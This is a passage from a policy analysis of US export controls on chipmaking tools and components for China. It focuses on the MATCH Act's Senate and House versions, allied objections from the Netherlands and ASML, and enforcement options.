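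| Radio-frequency generators | Advanced Energy, MKS | Daihen, Trumpf | Generators for less demanding tools; the most precise are still foreign |
| Valves and gas controls | Swagelok, MKS | VAT, Fujikin, Horiba | Many standard parts; fewer of the cleanest and fastest |
| Ceramic parts | CoorsTek | Kyocera, NGK | Simple parts and some heaters; the best wafer holders are still foreign |

American suppliers matter most in radio-frequency generators and some gas controls. In most component categories, a Japanese or European company makes a competing product, and Japanese and European suppliers are stronger than American ones in optics and pumps.

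The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to sell them parts from the United States. McGuire says that allied governments restrict components only if they are specially designed for tools that those governments control for all of China. A Japanese company can therefore sell an ordinary generator to a listed Chinese toolmaker. In many cases, an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia can also sell one that it builds there with little American content, unless BIS has marked the buyer with Footnote 5. McGuire wants BIS to apply the Footnote 5 rule to all Chinese toolmakers and to suspend the allied exemptions.

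He also notes that toolmakers often design machines to accept parts from several suppliers, which makes an American ban easier to get round. Elsewhere in his testimony he says that ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on sophisticated components that only American companies make. Both can be true of different parts. A control on the American-only components would have much more effect, but he doesn't identify them.

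Changing suppliers still takes work. A generator from a new supplier can alter the plasma in an etcher even if its rated power is the same, so the toolmaker has to adjust the machine and the fab may have to qualify it again.

### Why component controls take longer to work

SMIC's 7 nm output comes mainly from machines it has already installed, most of them foreign. A ban on selling components to Naura would not stop those machines, but it would reduce the number or quality of new tools Naura could offer when SMIC next expands or replaces a machine.

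A ban on component sales could take about a year to affect Chinese chip production. If allied governments stopped sales in January 2027 and a Chinese toolmaker had six months of stock, its deliveries would begin to fall in the middle of the year. Chinese fabs often test a machine for months before accepting it, so their production might not suffer until 2028. Meanwhile, the toolmaker would look for Chinese parts, and the ban would guarantee customers for anyone who could make them.

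Component controls affect present output more when the component is also a spare part. A generator made for a new Chinese etcher might also replace a failed one in an American machine at SMIC. If allied controls covered sales to toolmakers but not to fabs or parts dealers, generators could still reach both kinds of machine. If the controls covered all of these buyers, they would also limit servicing, and their effect on existing lines would depend on how many parts the fabs had in stock.

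## Testing a proposed fix: the MATCH Act

Allied companies can still sell machines to fabs that American companies may no longer supply, and can still repair machines there. Chinese toolmakers can also still buy Japanese and European parts. The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would set a deadline for other governments to close these gaps. If a government missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to tools exported from that country.

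### Where the bill stands

Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and the Senate in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In June its House sponsor, the Republican Michael Baumgartner, offered a revised version as an amendment to the House's defence bill. In July senators were planning to add the MATCH Act to their own defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In November three House committee chairmen called for Congress to pass it that way (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026).

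On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the final defence package. Eastland reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval the bill needed. As of 4 December 2026 the MATCH Act is not law. Negotiators have not published the package, both chambers still have to vote on it, and the president has to sign it. The package is likely to pass, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

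Eastland's sources described the changes to the bill as minimal. Until the package appears, the best guides to its contents are the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), both from April. Baumgartner's June version, the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps the April House text's deadlines, servicing rule and expiry date. The dates in the table apply if the president signs on 20 December 2026.

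| | Senate text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for other governments to match US controls | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Deadline without and with the extension | 19 May or 17 August 2027 | 17 August or 16 October 2027 |
| Companies whose every fab the bill covers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, with affiliates and partners; all Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; all Chinese toolmakers |
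| Other Chinese-owned fabs | Covered if they make advanced-node chips | Covered if they make advanced-node chips |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence, which officials would refuse | Licence |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months to comply. Eight months matches both the House's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension, so the report does not show which deadline the negotiators chose.

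ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* stresses that the bill would write existing equipment controls into law, so no later president could remove them alone. That would be a large change, since BIS can now revise its rules without Congress. ChinaTalk describes the resulting controls as nearly permanent, but they would not be if the final text keeps the House's five-year expiry.

### Which tools the country-wide control would cover

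The House and Senate texts both cover immersion scanners for any Chinese-owned fab, including one that makes only 28 nm chips. The House text lists scanners by their export-control codes and drops one of the technical conditions, which appears to add models that the current code leaves out. The Senate text also lists etchers that work at very low temperatures, tools for making through-silicon vias, and cobalt deposition tools.

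Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that after an amendment dropped the low-temperature etchers, DUV scanners were the only tools left under a country-wide ban. That understates the bill, because both texts of the bill direct officials to add any tool that China cannot make in volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's.

The Senate text makes this a hard test for a Chinese tool to pass. Chinese companies would have to be able to meet 75 per cent of demand from China and the other countries of concern, with a machine that an advanced chipmaker outside those countries would be as willing to use as the leading one. Chinese toolmakers have only about half of the home market even in stripping and cleaning, their strongest area, so almost every important type of tool could end up on the list. The House text requires only "high volume"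 and gives no number, so officials would have more freedom to keep ordinary etchers off the list.

Much of the harm to ordinary chipmaking therefore depends on a list that officials have yet to write. Both texts reduce that harm by exempting existing foreign-owned fabs in China from the country-wide control. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC would benefit, though they would still need their present American licences. It is unclear whether SK Hynix's empty cleanroom in Dalian would count as an existing fab.

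### Does it reach tools built by overseas subsidiaries?

The bill would reach these tools mainly through its definition of an "allied supplier country", which is any country that makes the covered tools and is not a country of concern, whether or not it is an American ally. Malaysia and Singapore would qualify because of the American-owned plants there, so they would face the same deadline as the Netherlands and Japan.

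If Malaysia did not adopt matching controls, BIS would have to claim authority over covered tools shipped from there. The bill removes most of the legal obstacles to this by covering any foreign-made tool with any American content, and any tool containing a chip that BIS presumes American technology helped to make. Moving final assembly to Japan would no longer help an American company either, since Japan would have to match the controls or lose its exemption.

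The rules for American-made tools are due at the end of the first period, but officials can extend the deadline for other countries. This could leave a gap of up to 90 days under the Senate text, or 60 under the House text, during which Lam might be able to ship a tool from Malaysia that it could no longer ship from California. BIS could shorten the gap by marking the covered fabs with Footnote 5, which would bring many subsidiaries' sales under the existing rules.

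The table shows how the bill would change five sales once American controls applied to a country that had not matched them.

| Sale | American rules now | Senate text | House committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML sells an immersion scanner to an independent Chinese fab making only 28 nm chips | No US licence; a Dutch one | Licence, refused | Licence, normally refused |
| Tokyo Electron sells an ordinary etcher from Japan to SMIC | No US licence | Barred | Barred |
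| An American company's Malaysian plant sells an ordinary etcher to Hua Hong's 40 nm fab | No US licence | Barred | No US licence, unless officials list the tool |
| The same plant sells that etcher to an independent Chinese fab making only older chips | No US licence | No US licence, unless officials list the tool | No US licence, unless officials list the tool |
| A Malaysian plant sells a generator to a Chinese toolmaker without Footnote 5 | Often no US licence | Barred | Barred |

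### Does it remove the need to identify single fabs?

Under the MATCH Act, a seller of immersion scanners would not have to know what a Chinese-owned fab makes, because that would not affect the licence.

For ordinary tools, the answer depends on which text Congress adopts. The Senate text would cover every Hua Hong fab, so officials would not have needed to find out what the company was building at Fab 8a. The House text does not name Hua Hong or Huawei, so their fabs would be covered only if officials found that they made advanced-node chips. The bill's supporters say Chinese companies buy equipment for older fabs and then move it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Only the Senate text would deal with that problem at Hua Hong.

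The Senate text also covers any company that has a joint venture, joint research agreement or similar arrangement with one of the named companies or a Chinese toolmaker. This addresses chipmakers that open their next fab under a new name. Officials would have to prove a business link instead of a production process, and a shareholding is easier to prove than a private contract. Read literally, the clause could also cover a South Korean chipmaker developing a machine with a Chinese toolmaker, which the drafters probably did not intend.

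Exporters might still lack a public list of covered tools and fabs. The Senate text requires officials to send Congress that list within 60 days, but to tell the public only that they have sent it. The later regulations could name the fabs, as the Entity List does.

Under the bill, as now, a new company with no traceable tie to the named ones would escape the controls until someone noticed that it was making advanced chips.

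### Does it stop backfilling?

On paper, the bill goes further against backfilling than any earlier American rule. Japan would have to stop Tokyo Electron from selling ordinary etchers to SMIC, for example, or the United States would try to block the sales itself.

Whether this would happen on time depends on what happens if officials do nothing and on when the rules on foreign tools are due. Under the Senate text, controls apply to a country only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could miss the deadline and certify nothing, and the text specifies no automatic consequence. Under the House text, the Commerce Department must act unless officials certify that every supplier country has matched the controls. Neither text gives a separate date for issuing the rules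 on foreign tools.

A government could also satisfy the bill without copying the American rules if its own policies had the "same practical effect". Officials could stretch that phrase to accept a Dutch promise of stricter case-by-case licensing. Baumgartner's June version would let them keep the certification confidential, so outsiders might be unable to check whether an ally had stopped the sales.

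The waiting period also gives Chinese fabs time to buy more scanners. At the 2024 and 2025 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, they would receive 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300 days. That would add 11 to 21 per cent to the estimated 350 already in China, and fabs that knew the deadline would try to buy faster. To grant an extension, officials would have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling, but neither text bars scanner sales in the meantime.

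### What it leaves to Chinese toolmakers

The bill treats Chinese toolmakers as restricted buyers. Once the controls applied to them, Japanese and European companies could no longer supply Naura or Aishengna with ordinary parts. The House text also requires officials to consider country-wide controls on generators, optics, lasers and the chucks that hold wafers in place. These provisions would achieve much of what McGuire has asked for on components.

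Chinese companies could still sell their own machines to any fab in China, and they would face less foreign competition. They would gain most in etching and deposition and least in inspection. A Chinese fab could still expand a 28 nm line with local tools for most steps, but it would also need a scanner, and Aishengna's scanner is still in trials. The bill's effect on Chinese output over the next few years therefore depends more on scanners than on anything else it controls.

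### The change on servicing

The Senate text of April would have required a licence for any work on a machine at a covered fab, with a policy of refusing such licences. Eastland reported that negotiators have softened the bill, which would now require ASML and other companies to get American permission to service restricted tools but would not ban the work outright.

A licence requirement can be almost as strict as a ban or restrict very little. The House text would have officials certify each year that they review servicing applications under the same presumption of denial as sales. If the final bill keeps that clause, the change may be smaller than it sounds. If negotiators dropped it, the administration could let ASML's engineers stay at SMIC and use the licences to limit what they do there.

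The change also weakens the argument that ASML's departure would hand its machines and data to Chinese rivals, because ASML would not have to leave China. But it reduces some of the pressure on scanners that China already owns, which a ban on new sales does not affect.

### The objections and the replies

The Dutch government has opposed the bill in public for months. Ministers travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing a week later, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed."

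The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers itself, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely careless and unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist, and said he would write to Congress too, according to UA.News, which drew on Politico.

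The Netherlands objects that it should decide what a Dutch company ships from Dutch soil, and it has a strong case. The Senate text partly concedes this by calling a diplomatic agreement the best path and mentioning "positive incentives", though it sets a deadline for reaching that agreement. The other Dutch objection, that the bill is unnecessary, is weaker. Existing Dutch licences may be enough to keep the best scanners out of China, but they have not stopped China from adding capacity for 7 nm chips.

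European officials have had little success in Washington. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which also drew on Politico, the White House told them the bill came from Congress and the administration had not wanted it. Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, reportedly asked ministers to handle the matter discreetly to avoid provoking Washington. Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, refused to change it to protect European industry. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML, would also lose business under the bill.

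ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. The experience with etching and deposition tools gives his argument some support, but Chinese scanner makers mainly lack expertise in optics and alignment, which extra orders alone will not supply quickly.

ASML also has a large commercial interest in the argument. Zhang puts China's share of ASML's 2025 net sales at 29.1 per cent. The 33 per cent cited earlier is higher, probably because it covers machines but not service.

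Another objection is that a ban on new scanners would make 28 nm chips and older memory scarcer. The Hindustan Times reports that the industry is counting on new Chinese output to bring down soaring memory prices. The shortage would come from plants that Chinese companies could not build or expand, since the bill would not close existing lines. Manufacturers elsewhere could fill part of the gap, but a new fab takes years to build. The shortage would follow directly from the country-wide control, and the sponsors have not really addressed it in their public statements.

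China objects to the whole package. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that, after the July reports, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, said "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest. The more serious worry is that Beijing would again restrict exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown argues that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely to provoke this. The bill's delay before foreign controls begin fits his description, but the bill also sets a deadline and names companies, which makes it more conspicuous than a quiet tightening of Dutch licences would be.

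The sponsors' main argument is about security. Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee that oversees export controls, says that China is using American and allied equipment to modernise its military and pursue dominance in AI. Brown's scenarios for continued scanner imports are the most specific version of this argument.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, adds that the bill would "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. The underlying complaint is fair, because ASML and Tokyo Electron sell much more to restricted Chinese companies than their American rivals do. But the bill would cut the allies' sales without restoring American ones, and American companies would also lose revenue, particularly from their foreign plants.

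### What Washington could do to a company that refused

If the Netherlands did not match the controls and ASML kept shipping scanners, American officials would have several ways to respond. The House text lists more of them than the Senate text.

- **Direct control and penalties.** BIS could require a licence for the scanner itself because of the chips inside it. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $120 million to $160 million for a scanner priced at $60 million to $80 million. Ninety unlicensed scanners would expose ASML to between $10.8 billion and $14.4 billion, about as much as it earns from China in a year or more.
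- **Components.** BIS could forbid American suppliers to sell parts for scanners bound for China. This would work best on parts that only American companies make, which do not include the lasers.
- **Rules on past violations.** General Prohibition 10 in the EAR forbids anyone to sell, finance or service an item knowing that it was involved in a violation. It could stop work on a machine that someone shipped illegally. It is a poor fit for scanners that ASML shipped lawfully under Dutch licences.
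- **Letters to chief executives.** The House text requires BIS to write to the heads of the companies concerned, setting out their obligations and the penalties. A company that had received such a letter could not easily plead a misunderstanding, as Applied Materials did.

These measures would probably be enough to make ASML comply. It has a subsidiary, customers and American staff within reach of US law, and it could not easily give up its US business to keep the fifth of its sales that comes from China. Tokyo Electron is in a similar position.

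The strongest measure the United States could take would be to cut ASML off from American goods and technology altogether. It would also be the hardest to use, because every leading chipmaker outside China depends on ASML's EUV scanners. Interrupting the supply of scanners would slow production of AI chips, the area where the bill is meant to protect a lead. ASML and the Dutch government know this, so they could reasonably expect fines or limits on parts instead.

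Officials would also need evidence. The Applied Materials case took almost five years even though the company was American. In the Netherlands, investigators would depend on a government that opposed the law they were enforcing. Under the House text, the letters would also go to toolmakers in China, which have little reason to obey them.

A foreign company would also have to consider Beijing's decrees against complying with foreign sanctions. ASML might find a Dutch control easier to comply with than an American one, because it could tell Chinese customers that its own government had left it no choice. This gives ASML a reason to prefer a negotiated Dutch rule, even though it opposes the bill.

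Another clause in the House text could become a weakness. It provides that nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt controls that allies' policies do not match in practice. The drafters probably wanted to protect American toolmakers from restrictions that their rivals escape. But if ASML or Tokyo Electron managed to avoid the controls, American companies could cite the clause to argue for looser controls on themselves.

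### The Trump administration and the trade truce

The bill would leave many decisions to an administration that has shown little interest in new equipment controls. ChinaTalk noted in June that BIS had not substantially updated the controls since December 2024. If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government could still ask Washington to accept a looser match, grant servicing licences freely or go slowly on enforcement.

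The timing adds to the pressure because Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly plan to meet in mid-December, when the defence bill may be awaiting a vote or a signature, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump could not reject the MATCH Act without vetoing the whole defence bill. But he could promise Beijing lenient licensing, which the House text's "presumption of denial" would permit more readily than the Senate's "policy of denying".

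The truce has also suspended BIS's affiliates rule. The Senate text would cover the affiliates of the five named chipmakers by statute, so a president could not suspend that requirement in a trade deal. The regulations would be due in May 2027 at the earliest, which leaves Beijing several months to bargain over how strictly officials write them.
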